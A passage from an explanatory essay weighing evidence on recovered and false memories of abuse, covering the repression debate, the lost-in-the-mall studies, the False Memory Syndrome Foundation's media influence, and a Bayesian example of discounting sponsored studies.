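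For the corroborated memories, Geraerts's team confirmed the abuse but had to take people's word that they had forgotten it, and people can be wrong about that too. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* describes people who talked about their abuse, later forgot those conversations, and then felt that they were remembering the abuse for the first time. It also describes a French survey of 3,346 people in which about a third of those who reported a recovered memory had always remembered the event and only later came to see it as abuse. Among those who had been unaware of the event, 90% recalled it outside therapy, often after a conversation or a media report about abuse.

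Williams had proof of abuse but little evidence that memories of it had been lost and then recovered. Geraerts also had corroborated abuse, but relied on people's own reports that they had forgotten it. Together, the two studies make a fairly strong case that some people stop recalling real abuse for years and then recall it. They don't show how often this happens, or whether these people could have recalled the abuse earlier if someone had asked.

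### Whether repression explains the forgetting

People can forget abuse for years without repression in the strict sense of an unconscious block. A child may not understand what is happening, may avoid thinking about it afterwards, and may then encounter no reminder for twenty years. The memory returns when something like a film or the birth of a daughter reminds the person of the abuse.

Many psychologists thought the argument over repression had ended in the 1990s. A group of sceptics, Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, reopened it in *The Return of the Repressed* (2019), arguing that the idea was still active in clinics, courts and universities. They took it to combine three beliefs: that people repress trauma, that the repressed material makes them ill, and that they must recover it to get better.

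In *Tilting at Windmills* (2020), Chris Brewin, a clinical psychologist at University College London, replied that the sceptics were attacking a view their opponents did not hold. He said that psychologists had agreed since the 1990s that recovered memories may be true, false or mixed, and that therapists should not search for them. He found 188 relevant articles on recovered or repressed memory published since 1993 and identified the 93 books and articles they cited most. He then read the works in that group that sceptics had accused of promoting repression. By his account, none of them specifically endorsed unconscious repression.

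The sceptics read the same works and disagreed. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists*, quoted one that described the "eruption into consciousness of memories that had been entirely repressed". Brewin could answer that clinicians often use "repressed" loosely to mean "forgotten", and a single phrase doesn't settle which meaning was intended. The sceptics had better evidence in the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, which describes the memory loss in dissociative amnesia as "always potentially reversible because the memory has been successfully stored". This claim about how the mind works closely resembles the strict idea of repression.

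Much of this exchange concerned who believes in unconscious repression. The two sides disagree less about whether it exists than the papers' titles suggest, because Brewin also says that evidence does not support the unconscious form. He defends the observation that people forget trauma and later recall it, and he thinks that explaining it is a separate problem. The possible explanations he lists include reminders, reinterpretation and deliberate efforts not to think about something.

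Brewin considers deliberate suppression a reasonable candidate for explaining long-term forgetting. Otgaar and colleagues disagree, replying that nobody has convincingly shown in a laboratory that people can suppress memories of their own lives, let alone for decades. They also cite a reanalysis that examined data from several suppression experiments in many defensible ways and found no consistent effect. This weakens the case for suppression as a known cause of long-term forgetting, though hour-long laboratory tasks are a poor model for a childhood spent avoiding a subject.

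Repression seems at least partly testable, although the sceptics also say that nobody can test it because the memory is by definition out of reach. Researchers could test whether victims of documented abuse forget it more often than equally old and equally rare events that were not traumatic. But believers in repression would need to say in advance what result would count against their view, and they seldom have.

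Both sides also worry about the courts. Brewin fears that lawyers who discredit repression will also discredit true memories. The sceptics fear wrongful convictions, and point out that several European countries have lengthened or abolished time limits for prosecuting sexual abuse partly on the premise that victims repress it. Legislatures could still have good reasons for longer limits without that premise, because many victims who remember the abuse wait years before telling anyone.

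### The argument over brain scans

Some researchers have looked for repression in the brain. In a 2025 article, the neuropsychologists Hans Markowitsch and Angelica Staniloiu defend dissociative amnesia as "a valid construct for repressed memories". *The neuroscience of dissociative amnesia and repressed memory* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2025), published in the same journal, reviewed 33 papers that had used brain imaging on patients with dissociative amnesia or proposed which brain regions are involved.

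The papers showed no consistent pattern in the brain regions linked to the memory loss. Nineteen connected it with the frontal or prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but with different parts of it. Fourteen named the temporal cortex and six the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories. Many papers described a single patient. The tasks also varied, and some did not involve remembering one's life. In one study patients lay still and relaxed, and in another they sorted real words from invented ones.

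Such varied methods would probably hide a consistent marker even if one existed, and the reviewers acknowledge that differences in tasks may explain part of the variation in the results. So the review shows that the scans have not established the condition, not that the condition doesn't exist. Even a consistent marker would not prove repression, because every failure to remember presumably has some counterpart in the brain, and a scan can't show whether the mind blocked a memory to protect itself.

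The patients may not have had dissociative amnesia at all. The triggers in Markowitsch and Staniloiu's examples included a concussion and a blow to the head from a metal door, as Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2025) noted in a short reply, *Repressed Memory and Dissociative Amnesia*. An earlier review of 128 case studies had found a possible physical cause in about a third. Some of the other patients may have been faking, particularly if they faced criminal charges. The reviewers therefore proposed the label "amnesia of uncertain aetiology" (memory loss of unknown cause). It is a sensible label for doctors to use until the evidence improves.

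### False memories of whole events

A *false memory* is a memory of an event or detail that did not occur. Everyone has false memories of details. In the 1990s Loftus and her student Jacqueline Pickrell wanted to know whether suggestion could create a false memory of an entire event, because some therapists' patients seemed to have acquired such memories.

Loftus and Pickrell's experiment, published in 1995, had 24 participants. An older relative of each described three real events from the participant's childhood, and the researchers added a made-up fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall. Participants wrote down what they remembered of all four and then discussed them in two interviews. Six (25%) reported full or partial memories of being lost. Loftus and Pickrell presented this as proof that such false memories were possible and said they could not estimate how many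 people were susceptible.

The study became one of the best known in psychology, but critics objected to its tiny sample and lack of a clear rule for what counted as a partial memory. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated it in Ireland with 123 participants and published their plans in advance. They excluded 63 other people whose relatives thought they might really have been lost in a shopping centre. In a typical invented story, a five-year-old ran ahead to the sweets aisle of a named local shop, lost sight of her mother, cried, and got help from an elderly lady.

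The interviewers were friendly but persistent, and encouraged participants to keep thinking because the memory might come back. Coders judged that 15% of participants had a full or partial false memory after the written stage, 19% after the first interview, and 35% after the second. The final figure exceeds the original 25%, which looks like a clear success.

But most of the 35% were partial memories, which could consist of one or two remembered details. Murphy and colleagues also asked participants, before revealing the trick, whether they remembered the event, and only 14% said they did. Another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened, which is unsurprising, since a trusted relative had apparently said so.

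Chris Brewin, who had replied to the sceptics, and Bernice Andrews reanalysed these data in *Lost in the Mall?* (2024). According to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), they divided the invented story into six core details: being lost, crying, the elderly woman's help, the reunion with the family, the place and the time. The people whom coders had judged to have a false memory confidently recalled about one and a half of the six details on average, and 30% recalled none.

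*Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) describes the rest of the reanalysis. About half the people with supposed false memories had mentioned a similar experience of their own, such as getting lost in a different shop. Andrews and Brewin removed people with possibly true experiences, required a minimum number of core details, and took account of what participants said about their own memories. This left about 4% of the sample, or roughly five people.

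The same experiment therefore supports a wide range of percentages:

| What counts as a case | Share |
|---|---|
| The participant remembers the event or believes that it happened | 66% |
| A mock juror thinks that the participant is remembering | 39% |
| Coders find a full or partial memory | 35% |
| The participant claims to remember the event | 14% |
| Coders find a full memory | 8% |
| The case meets Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 4% |

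The jurors' figure comes from a slightly smaller set of 111 interviews. The other figures differ mostly in how much a person has to remember, who decides whether it counts as a memory, and how fragments of real memory are counted. Suppose a woman did get lost on a beach at the age of six, and after two interviews she describes crying in a shop in Charleville. Andrews and Brewin would say that she may have moved a true memory to the wrong setting. Wade, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, reply that memory always builds on fragments of real experience, so false memories should contain them. They add that even a low rate of false memories can matter in practice.

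Both positions are defensible, and the choice between them depends on what the number is for. The participants' own claims are most relevant to whether a witness would swear to an invented event, and even those who said they remembered rated their willingness to testify at only 5.3 out of 10. Belief without memory may be enough to make a daughter stop speaking to her father. Andrews and Brewin's strict rule suits tests of the claim that people can acquire an entire memory from nothing, which textbooks and expert witnesses have sometimes presented as the original study's finding.

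The coding was also not very reliable. Researchers measure agreement between coders on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and Szojka and colleagues say good studies reach about 0.8. Murphy's coders reached 0.60, and Andrews and Brewin's reached 0.49 on their worst item. The exact values of the 35% and the 4% therefore deserve little weight.

Royal Holloway's press release also needs careful reading. It announced that half of those with supposed false memories "had actually been lost before", but the researchers had only the participants' own accounts of those earlier events, in a study about how unreliable such accounts can be. Both teams also had positions to defend. Brewin had argued for years that others exaggerated false memory rates, and Loftus co-wrote the reply defending the successor to her own experiment.

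Other experiments support the basic finding. Murphy and colleagues summarise a combined analysis of eight studies, which classed about 30% of participants as having false memories and another 23% as accepting the false event to some degree. Researchers have persuaded people that they took a childhood ride in a hot-air balloon or spilled punch on a bride, which are much less common than getting lost. Here too, the estimates depend on how researchers define a false memory. One team reported in 2015 that 70% of its participants developed false memories of committing a crime. A group led by Kimberley Wade, who later led the reply to Andrews and Brewin, separated memories from beliefs and reduced the figure to between 26% and 30%.

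### From the shopping centre to the courtroom

We cannot infer the rate of false abuse memories from these experiments. Szojka and colleagues argue that the laboratory rate probably overstates the rate in real cases. Experimenters supply a full story, attribute it to a relative and place it among true ones, and the participant has nothing to lose by going along. Most people also find abuse less plausible than getting lost. In a 1999 experiment, most children accepted neither of two false events, but the rest accepted being lost far more often than receiving an enema.

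Wade's group argues that the laboratory rate may understate how often false memories form in real cases, which can involve stronger suggestion. A patient may see a therapist every week for years, while an experimenter interviews each participant only twice.

Szojka's objections are convincing for children who report recent abuse, the subject of most of her evidence, but less so for recovered memory. An adult who has read several books about abuse knows what such a story contains, and a therapist who tells her that abuse probably caused her depression has made it plausible that she was abused. The experiments establish that suggestion can create a memory of an event that never took place, but evidence from therapy is needed to show whether therapists have done this with abuse.

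### False memories from therapy

Some of that evidence comes from *retractors*, people who reported abuse and later decided it had not happened. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* reviews 17 articles about them. In a survey of 40 retractors, 37 said they had recovered their memories during therapy, and 33 said the therapist had suggested abuse before they remembered any. Their treatments included hypnosis, dream interpretation and guided imagery, in which a patient pictures a scene the therapist describes. Twenty-eight had also read *The Courage to Heal*, a popular self-help book that lists supposed signs of forgotten abuse.

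A retraction doesn't prove that the abuse never happened. Families may press people to withdraw an accusation, and later beliefs may have altered a retractor's memory of therapy. In one survey, 20 retractors reported more social pressure when they recovered the memories than when they gave them up, but this too is their own account. People who retract and agree to be interviewed are also an unusual group, and no one knows how many patients they represent.

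Recordings avoid most of these problems. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* (Radcliffe and Patihis, 2025) describes an Italian case in which a court convicted a psychotherapist of unintentionally causing serious psychological injury by fostering false memories of sexual abuse. The therapist had recorded the sessions, so memory experts could identify the suggestive techniques. Many patients in the 1980s and 1990s recovered memories of murder and torture by satanic cults, but investigators did not find the bodies or other traces that such crimes would have left.

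Suggestive therapy has almost certainly produced false memories of abuse, but how often is much harder to establish. In a survey of 2,326 Americans, 5% reported that in therapy they had recovered memories of abuse they had not had before. Recovery was about twenty times as common among those whose therapists had discussed repressed memories. This fits the idea that therapists plant memories, but Brewin points out that the survey did not ask who raised the subject first, or whether the discussion came before the memory. In a similar French survey, patients were more likely than therapists to raise the subject.

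Brewin adds that people recovered memories in many kinds of therapy, including behaviour therapy, which has no concept of repression, and that the surveys did not show whether the memories were false. He thinks the simplest explanation is that people forget many unpleasant things and therapy gives them time to remember. That is plausible for much of the 5%, since more of them recalled emotional abuse than sexual abuse, but it would not explain a patient who recalls a satanic murder.

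### "False memory syndrome"

None of the evidence above depends on the existence of a "false memory syndrome." The term became widely known through the False Memory Syndrome Foundation, which parents accused of abuse helped to found in 1992. Neither the DSM nor the World Health Organization's classification of diseases lists the syndrome, and no one has established a set of symptoms for diagnosing it.

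The name "false memory syndrome" appears in academic journals, including the titles of three of the 17 articles on retractors. A reader or a language model could easily conclude from this that medicine recognises the condition. They could also wrongly conclude that false memories are a myth because the syndrome has no official standing. Official listing is a poor test of a scientific claim in either direction. Dissociative amnesia, for example, is in the DSM, but its inclusion has not settled whether the mechanism exists.

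### What professionals believe

Surveys show that many therapists believe in repression. Radcliffe and Patihis found that more than 78% of 178 British mental health professionals believed in it to some degree, and more than 84% believed in dissociative amnesia. In an Italian survey of about 400 cognitive behavioural therapists and trainees, 83% agreed that the mind can unconsciously block memories of trauma.

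Researchers who study memory are much more sceptical. When Saul Kassin and colleagues surveyed 64 experts on eyewitness testimony for a 2001 paper, only 22% endorsed the statement that people can repress memories of trauma for many years and then recover them. Jurors and legal professionals hold views closer to those of therapists. *Repressed Memory and Dissociative Amnesia in Court* (Mangiulli, Battista and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 73% of American jurors and 50% of judges believed in long-term repression, and 78% of British legal professionals agreed that people often repress traumatic memories.

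It is unclear whether therapists' belief in repressed memory is rising. Sceptics who pooled surveys found that belief among clinical psychologists rose from 61% in the 1990s to 76% since 2010. But a 2014 study by Lawrence Patihis and colleagues, several of them also sceptics, found less belief among mainstream clinicians than in the 1990s. The surveys used different questions and covered different kinds of therapist, so neither trend is certain.

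Brewin objected that people who agree that trauma "can be repressed" may only mean that someone can push it out of mind. The objection was reasonable, and Otgaar and other sceptics tested it by asking follow-up questions of 909 people who agreed that traumatic memories are often repressed. Of these, 81% said that such memories are unconscious. Most of the public who endorse repression therefore do seem to mean something like the disputed idea of unconscious repression.

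The answers may still not reflect settled opinions. Mangiulli and colleagues surveyed Belgian judges, prosecutors and lawyers, and 86% of the 57 who answered the question agreed that memory can unconsciously block out trauma. But 14 of the 57 said they had learned about repressed memory and dissociative amnesia from the survey itself, which began by defining both terms. These surveys help to explain why so many texts treat repression as established when memory researchers do not, but they are not evidence about how memory works.

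| Claim | Support | Who disagrees, and about what |
|---|---|---|
| People can go years without recalling real abuse and later recall it | Fairly strong, but the frequency is unknown | Few researchers reject it outright; sceptics say that many cases involve reinterpretation or forgotten earlier recall |
| A special mechanism of repression causes this | Weak | Many therapists accept repression, and Markowitsch and Staniloiu defend dissociative amnesia; Brewin considers the cause unresolved |
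| Suggestion can create false memories of whole events | Strong that it happens; estimates of the rate depend on the definition | Andrews and Brewin think that researchers have greatly overestimated the rate; Szojka and colleagues doubt that it applies to abuse cases |
| Suggestive therapy has produced false memories of abuse | Strong that it has happened, but the frequency is unknown | Brewin accepts the danger but doubts that suggestion explains most recoveries in therapy; other critics question what retractions prove |
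| "False memory syndrome" is a recognised condition | None as a diagnosis | Some advocates for accused parents and some academic authors have used the term as if it named a condition |

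## Who shaped the public account of recovered memory?

Most of the therapists, judges and jurors in those surveys had probably never read an experimental study of memory. They more likely learned about recovered memory from self-help books, television or reports of trials, and two opposing movements supplied much of that material. Abuse survivors and their therapists won the public's attention in the 1980s. From 1992, the False Memory Syndrome Foundation, a charity for parents who said their adult children had falsely accused them of abuse, drew much of that attention to itself.

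### The survivors' movement

Women began to publish accounts of incest in the late 1970s, according to *Suppressing Memory*, after researchers had paid the subject almost no attention for many years. When one researcher interviewed 930 randomly chosen women, 16% said that a relative had sexually abused them before they were 18. Therapists had little training in helping incest victims, and self-help authors partly filled the gap.

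The most successful of these authors were Ellen Bass and Laura Davis, who wrote *The Courage to Heal* (1988). The literary critic Frederick Crews, who thought the book did great harm, reported in The New York Review of Books in 1994 that it had sold more than 750,000 copies before its third edition. Bass and Davis, who had a cause and a bestseller to defend, replied to their critics in that edition. Their reply, *Honoring the Truth*, described an "emerging backlash" against survivors, their therapists and books like their own. But another essay in the same magazine, also scathing about the movement, conceded that a claim about forgotten abuse could not be discredited just because it came from activists.

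*Michelle Remembers* (1980), one of the movement's books, was much worse than a self-help book. In it, the psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder and his former patient Michelle Smith, whom he married, described her supposed memories of childhood abuse by satanists. Television talk shows promoted the book, and it stayed popular after others had debunked it. Therapists who went on to treat patients for satanic abuse had a strong professional reason not to back down, because they would have had to admit that they might have harmed the people they were trying to help.

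Recovered memories could also support lawsuits. In 1989 Washington became the first state to let people sue within three years of remembering childhood abuse, and by the end of 1992 another 18 states had similar laws, according to a 2021 article in Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry. Someone who recovered a memory at forty could now seek damages, so the people accused needed a legal defence.

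### A family dispute and a foundation

In December 1990 Jennifer Freyd, a psychology professor at the University of Oregon, entered therapy because she was anxious about a visit from her parents. She told Mad in America that the therapist asked whether anyone had abused her. She said no, but later that day began to have flashbacks, and over the next few weeks she remembered her father molesting her. Her father, the mathematician Peter Freyd, denies that any abuse took place. He and his wife, Pamela, blamed the therapist. *U-Turn on Memory Lane* (Stanton, 1997) reports that Jennifer says her memories did not come from hypnosis or any of the other methods her parents later campaigned against. She never sued her parents, and no court has decided whether the accusation is true.

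Her parents made the dispute public. In October 1991 her mother, Pamela Freyd, published an anonymous account in a small journal (Butler, 1995, *Marshalling the Media*). She later told reporters that she had written it. In March 1992 the Freyds founded the False Memory Syndrome Foundation in Philadelphia with other families and a group of academics. Pamela Freyd, its executive director, wrote in 1999 that the foundation existed because many lawsuits against families relied only on recovered memories.

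The foundation was small. Stanton put its membership at about 3,000 and its budget at $750,000 a year, and Mad in America found nearly $8 million in donations in the foundation's tax returns. The foundation closed at the end of 2019, saying that people could now find support and information online.

The foundation's scientific advisory board mattered more than its money. By 1995 the board had 47 members, including Elizabeth Loftus; Ulric Neisser, a founder of cognitive psychology; and Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy. Harrison Pope, who co-wrote the 2023 database search on dissociative amnesia, was also a member. The foundation told its supporters that the board "has given our efforts credibility".

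Not every adviser was chosen for scientific expertise. Crews told Mad in America that Pamela Freyd invited him to be an adviser after his 1994 essay, and that he replied, "I'm not a scientist." She answered that he could help the foundation reach liberal, educated readers, and he joined.

### How the news turned

Before the foundation existed, journalists mostly took the accusers' side. In *The Reality of Repressed Memories*, Loftus (1993) lists 1990 and 1991 stories about newly recovered memories in *Time*, *Newsweek*, *Glamour*, *Seventeen*, the *Washington Post* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Stanton calls the coverage of those years uncritical and says some of the accounts turned out to be exaggerated or invented.

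In a study published in 1996, the sociologist Katherine Beckett examined how *Time*, *Newsweek*, *U.S. News & World Report* and *People* covered child sexual abuse. According to Stanton's summary of her results, more than 80% of the coverage in 1991 favoured survivors' stories and took recovered memory for granted. By 1994, more than 80% focused on false accusations, often supposedly arising from false memories.

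The research had not reversed in those three years. Linda Meyer Williams published her follow-up of abused girls in 1994, and Loftus and Pickrell published the shopping mall experiment in 1995. So a reader who judged the science by the magazines would have changed sides with little scientific reason.

Beckett gave the foundation much of the credit for the change, partly because it had made influencing the media its most important objective. Pamela Freyd had urged accused parents to talk to reporters and appear on talk shows, to satisfy the media's "craving for human drama". But four magazines are a narrow sample, and the study can't separate the effect of the foundation's work from that of other events in those years. Several prosecutions of day-care workers had gone badly wrong, and in 1994 Gary Ramona, a California wine executive, won a malpractice case against his daughter's therapists.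 The foundation claimed credit for the change and its enemies blamed the foundation for it, so both had reasons to overstate its influence.

In July 1992 the *New York Times* ran an article that compared accusations based on recovered memory to witch-hunts. According to Stanton, the article quoted several of the foundation's advisers without mentioning their affiliation, did not make clear that accused parents had helped to start the group, and described Pamela Freyd, an educator, as a psychologist. Readers would have taken the advisers for independent experts who happened to agree.

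In 1995 the public television series *Frontline* broadcast "Divided Memories", a four-hour documentary. Its director, Ofra Bikel, said that her team had looked at hundreds of cases and found only one corroborated recovered memory. Ross Cheit, a professor at Brown University, asked a student to search news and legal databases, and the student found six within hours. Cheit had a personal stake in the question, because he had recovered a memory of abuse himself and had obtained a taped confession from the abuser. He has since collected 110 cases that he considers corroborated. These cases cannot show how common such memories are, but they suggest that Bikel's team did not search thoroughly.

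The foundation and its supporters also pressured opponents. When *Newsweek* asked the journalist Katy Butler to write about the backlash against recovered memory, the Freyds and two advisers complained that she was biased, and the magazine dropped the story. They said they wanted accuracy, not censorship. Supporters of the cause picketed the Seattle therapist David Calof, who said that fighting the campaign took so much time and money that he had to stop publishing his newsletter on abuse.

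Stanton's article is itself slanted. It calls the foundation a public relations "machine" and presents recovered memory as better established than many researchers would accept. But Stanton also reports the view of another journalist, Stephen Fried, that critics shouldn't demonise the foundation for being good at advocacy, and that weighing its claims was the media's job.

Lobbying and journalists' own sympathies both slanted the coverage. Kitzinger found in *Tystade röster och falska minnen* that some journalists identified with men who said they had been falsely accused. A male reporter could defend his instinct that such a man was innocent, while a female colleague who doubted the man's innocence risked being called biased.

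### The syndrome and the epidemic

The foundation's greatest success was the term in its name, "false memory syndrome". John Kihlstrom, a psychologist on its board, defined the syndrome as a condition in which a person's identity and relationships centre on a traumatic memory that is "objectively false" but strongly believed. According to Mad in America, the Freyds coined the term, but Pamela Freyd says it came from many families and professionals responding to talk of a "repressed memory syndrome".

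In 1993, seventeen researchers objected to the term "false memory syndrome". They called it "a non-psychological term originated by a private foundation" and suggested leaving it to the popular press. But the foundation's advisers later described an epidemic, and two of them cited data from 12,000 families as evidence for the syndrome.

Kenneth Pope, a psychologist who had studied the harm therapists do to patients, examined these claims in *Memory, Abuse, and Science* (1996). He asked how anyone had established that the memories were objectively false. The foundation documented cases by telephoning the families who contacted it, usually the accused parents. Pope found no published method for checking what had happened, and no sign that researchers had routinely met the people said to have the syndrome. The figure of 12,000 families is therefore the number of disputes, and some of the accused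 parents may have been guilty.

In 1992, Pamela Freyd had offered members two answers to that worry. She described them as "a good looking bunch of people", well dressed and smiling, and she suggested lie detector tests. Appearance is no evidence of innocence, and lie detector results are little better. In the foundation's own survey, 14% of the smaller group who had taken a test said they had failed, but that is weak evidence of how many were guilty.

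The largest estimates of the epidemic were based on a survey of American and British therapists that Debra Poole and colleagues published in 1995. They reported that about a quarter of the therapists thought it important to recover memories, believed they could identify hidden memories in the first session, and used at least two techniques to recover them. Other writers multiplied shares like this by the number of people in therapy. Crews called a million persuaded patients since 1988 "a conservative guess". Another adviser, Robyn Dawes, calculated that at least 1,475,833 women had recently seen therapists who used two or more of the techniques.

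Those figures measure possible exposure to a risk, not false memories. Kenneth Pope cites the therapist Karen Olio's critique that one version of the survey asked about techniques used with "abuse victims", some of whom had presumably always remembered their abuse. A therapist who let one such patient keep a journal and bring in family photographs would have met the survey's standard for technique. Stephen Lindsay, who co-wrote the survey, conceded that there were "far too little data" for firm statements about how common risky memory work was.

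The later American survey in which 5% of respondents had recovered memories of abuse in therapy gives a better idea of the scale. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Clinical Psychological Science* reports that 122 of the 1,082 respondents who had been in therapy had recovered a memory of abuse. One in five said a therapist had raised the possibility of repressed memories, most often those who began therapy in the 1990s. So the practices that worried the foundation were not rare. But the claim of an epidemic depends on such memories being false, and the survey did not establish whether any of the 122 were.

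None of this shows that the accused families were lying or that the foundation was wrong to worry. The foundation's strongest defence is that some people had suffered badly. Patricia Burgus, a former patient of the Chicago psychiatrist Bennett Braun, said her treatment had convinced her that she had belonged to a satanic cult, and she received a $10.5 million settlement in 1997. Mad in America says that the foundation helped to start lawsuits like hers, while Pamela Freyd says that it only reported on them. *The Forgotten Lessons of the Recovered Memory Movement* (Watters, 2022) describes therapists who advertised that they could unearth repressed memories, and accusations that broke up families. Ethan Watters, a journalist, had co-written a book on the subject with one of the foundation's advisers, but court records and former patients' accounts support much of that history.

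The argument over the foundation's motives has continued since it closed. In *The Memory War*, Heaney (2021) tells the story largely through Jennifer Freyd, under a headline stating that her parents helped "countless sex offenders". *New York Magazine Describes False Memory as "A Defense for Sex Offenders"* (Barth's Notes, 2021) calls the headline bad faith. The headline does blur two claims, because an argument about false memory can help a guilty defendant, as any good defence argument can, without having been invented for that purpose.

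### Expert witnesses on both sides

Expert witnesses are commonly paid, and lawyers choose those whose views will help their case. According to Mad in America, Loftus has appeared for the defence in more than 300 trials of people accused of sexual abuse and never for a plaintiff in such a case. In *How Elizabeth Loftus Changed the Meaning of Memory*, Aviv (2021) describes how the film producer Harvey Weinstein sought Loftus's help after his indictment for rape. Loftus says everyone deserves a fair defence.

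On the other side, therapists testified in hundreds of cases that people commonly repress traumatic memories, according to Skeptic's *The Persistence of Memory … and of the Memory Wars*. Bessel van der Kolk, who wrote *The Body Keeps the Score*, has testified for the prosecution in several cases about delayed memories of abuse by priests. He told Mad in America that he teaches about 60,000 people a year online, so his income and reputation depend on trauma theory much as Loftus's reputation depends on false memory.

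An expert on how memory fails may testify mostly for the accused because an accuser's lawyer has little use for that testimony, so a one-sided list of cases doesn't prove that the witness was hired to lie. The more likely problem is that each side can choose a sincere expert who already agrees with it, as the sugar trade did when it chose a scientist. The jury then hears two confident positions in a dispute where many researchers are less confident.

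Critics outside the courtroom have stakes too. Crook, a persistent critic of the shopping mall experiment, had sued her parents over recovered memories and won, with Loftus as an expert against her. This gives her a motive to attack the experiment, but it doesn't affect whether her claim that some early participants were dropped is true.

Wrongly believing an accusation and wrongly doubting one can both do serious harm. In 1990 a California jury convicted George Franklin of murdering an eight-year-old girl, largely because his daughter said she had recovered a memory of the killing. A federal court overturned the conviction in 1995, and prosecutors declined to retry him. His daughter had also accused him of two other murders, and in 2018 DNA evidence helped to convict another man of both. Stanton describes the opposite error in a Canadian civil case. An adviser to the foundation testified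 that a woman who accused a doctor of abuse might have false memory syndrome, even though the doctor had already confessed to criminal charges of abusing her.

### What later texts repeat

Readers who never saw this coverage still encounter its effects. "False memory syndrome" became a heading in the *Reader's Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index that librarians and students used to find magazine articles. *No Thanks For the Memories*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, tells the foundation's story from the parents' side and calls Pamela Freyd a psychologist, the same mistake the *New York Times* made in 1992.

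People make stronger claims about textbooks than the evidence supports. Bethany Brand, a psychologist who has published papers on the content of psychology textbooks, told Mad in America that they have "a huge bias toward the false memory position". She noted that Henry Gleitman, who wrote a very influential introductory textbook, advised the foundation. She also said that abnormal psychology textbooks all cover the main false memory experiments, but that none cite studies in which patients with delayed memories scored lower on suggestibility. That omission is easy to check and would matter if it is as general as she says. But Gleitman's role is weak evidence of bias, since many leading psychologists sat on the foundation's board, and a textbook may cover the experiments because they are important.

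Critics of the foundation also copy from one another. *The False Memory Fallacy* (Esat, 2025), an essay in a student journal, relies repeatedly on Heaney and on Mad in America, and takes its total for donations from Mad in America. It changes that source's "more than 300" trials for Loftus to "almost 300". It also says that most introductory psychology books include the syndrome, but cites no count. A search that found all three texts would seem to show three independent critics, although the essay adds almost no evidence of its own on these points.

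The sharpest contradiction is between Wikipedia and the psychiatric manuals. Wikipedia's article on repressed memory calls it "largely discredited", with a link to the article on pseudoscience, and defines it as an inability to recall autobiographical information, usually of a traumatic or stressful nature. The DSM-5 lists dissociative amnesia as a diagnosis and defines it in almost the same words, adding that the loss must be inconsistent with ordinary forgetting. The World Health Organization's classification also lists dissociative amnesia. A chatbot could therefore tell one user that the idea is discredited and another that it is an official disorder, citing a respectable source each time.

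Neither Wikipedia nor the manuals settle the question. Wikipedia's opening is reasonable about an unconscious mechanism of repression, but careless about the fact that people forget events and later recall them. The same article later accepts that researchers have corroborated some recovered memories. Its editors have argued over bias in this area for years, as *Talk:False memory syndrome/Archive 1* records. The manuals name a kind of memory loss without establishing what causes it.

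### Which claims depend on advocacy

"False memory syndrome" and the claim that it is an epidemic depend almost entirely on the foundation and its advisers. On the other side, survivors' advocates and therapists did the most to spread two ideas with no better support: the stories of organised satanic cults and the belief that a checklist of symptoms can reveal forgotten abuse.

The finding that memory is suggestible, by contrast, predates the foundation. As Kenneth Pope points out in *Memory, Abuse, and Science*, William James wrote in 1890 that false memories "are by no means rare", and Frederic Bartlett had shown by 1932 how people distort a story as they retell it. Later experiments also support the finding.

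Some evidence of forgetting is also independent of the dispute. The hospital records that Williams used date from the 1970s, before either movement had begun to argue about recovered memory. The American Psychological Association later appointed a panel that included therapists and memory researchers, Loftus among them. According to *Suppressing Memory*, the panel split sharply along professional lines after three years of work. But both groups agreed that people can remember abuse they had long forgotten and can also form convincing memories of events that never happened.

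## How far should an interested origin lower confidence in a finding?

The asbestos research that tobacco companies promoted was correct, although they promoted it for a bad reason. Rejecting it because of its backers would have been the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin. Nobody needs to ask who paid for a mathematical proof, because any competent reader can check each step.

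An experiment is harder to check because readers of the report were not in the laboratory. They have to trust that the researchers did what they described and would have reported the opposite result if they had found it. A sponsor with a stake in the answer gives readers a reason to doubt this. A safety finding paid for by such a sponsor is therefore weaker evidence, even though the funding doesn't make the product any more dangerous.

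### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a new food dye, and a reader initially thinks it equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Studies are sometimes wrong, so an independent study reports "safe" with probability 0.75 if the dye is safe and 0.25 if it is not. Dividing 0.75 by 0.25 gives a *likelihood ratio* of 3, which measures how strongly a "safe" report supports safety. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, the reader multiplies the odds by this ratio. After a "safe" report, even odds become 3 to 1, so the reader should be 75% confident that the dye is safe.

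Now suppose the company sponsors the study and would publish "safe" regardless of the truth in 80% of cases, perhaps by choosing a test too weak to detect harm. In the other 20% it reports honestly. The probabilities become:

- if the dye is safe, 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95
- if the dye is unsafe, 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, and the reader's confidence rises only from 50% to 53%. A more honest company's report would be worth more:

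| How often the company publishes "safe" regardless | Chance of "safe" if the dye is safe | Chance of "safe" if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 75% |
| 20% of cases | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 67% |
| 50% of cases | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 80% of cases | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |

A reader who took the report for independent work and then learned of the sponsor should therefore lower their confidence from 75% to 53%, but not below 50%, because discounting a report only moves belief back towards where it stood before the report. Learning of the sponsor wouldn't weaken any good independent evidence the reader already had that the dye was safe.

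The report would count against the dye only if the company were more likely to publish "safe" when the dye was dangerous than when it was safe. This could happen if companies commissioned reassuring studies mainly when they privately suspected harm. But a reader would need evidence of that beyond the sponsor's name, such as internal files like those of the cigarette makers.

Each further report from the company adds little evidence. Ten separate studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, have a combined ratio of about 3, the same as one independent study. The studies must be separate, because copies of the same report add no evidence, whoever wrote it.

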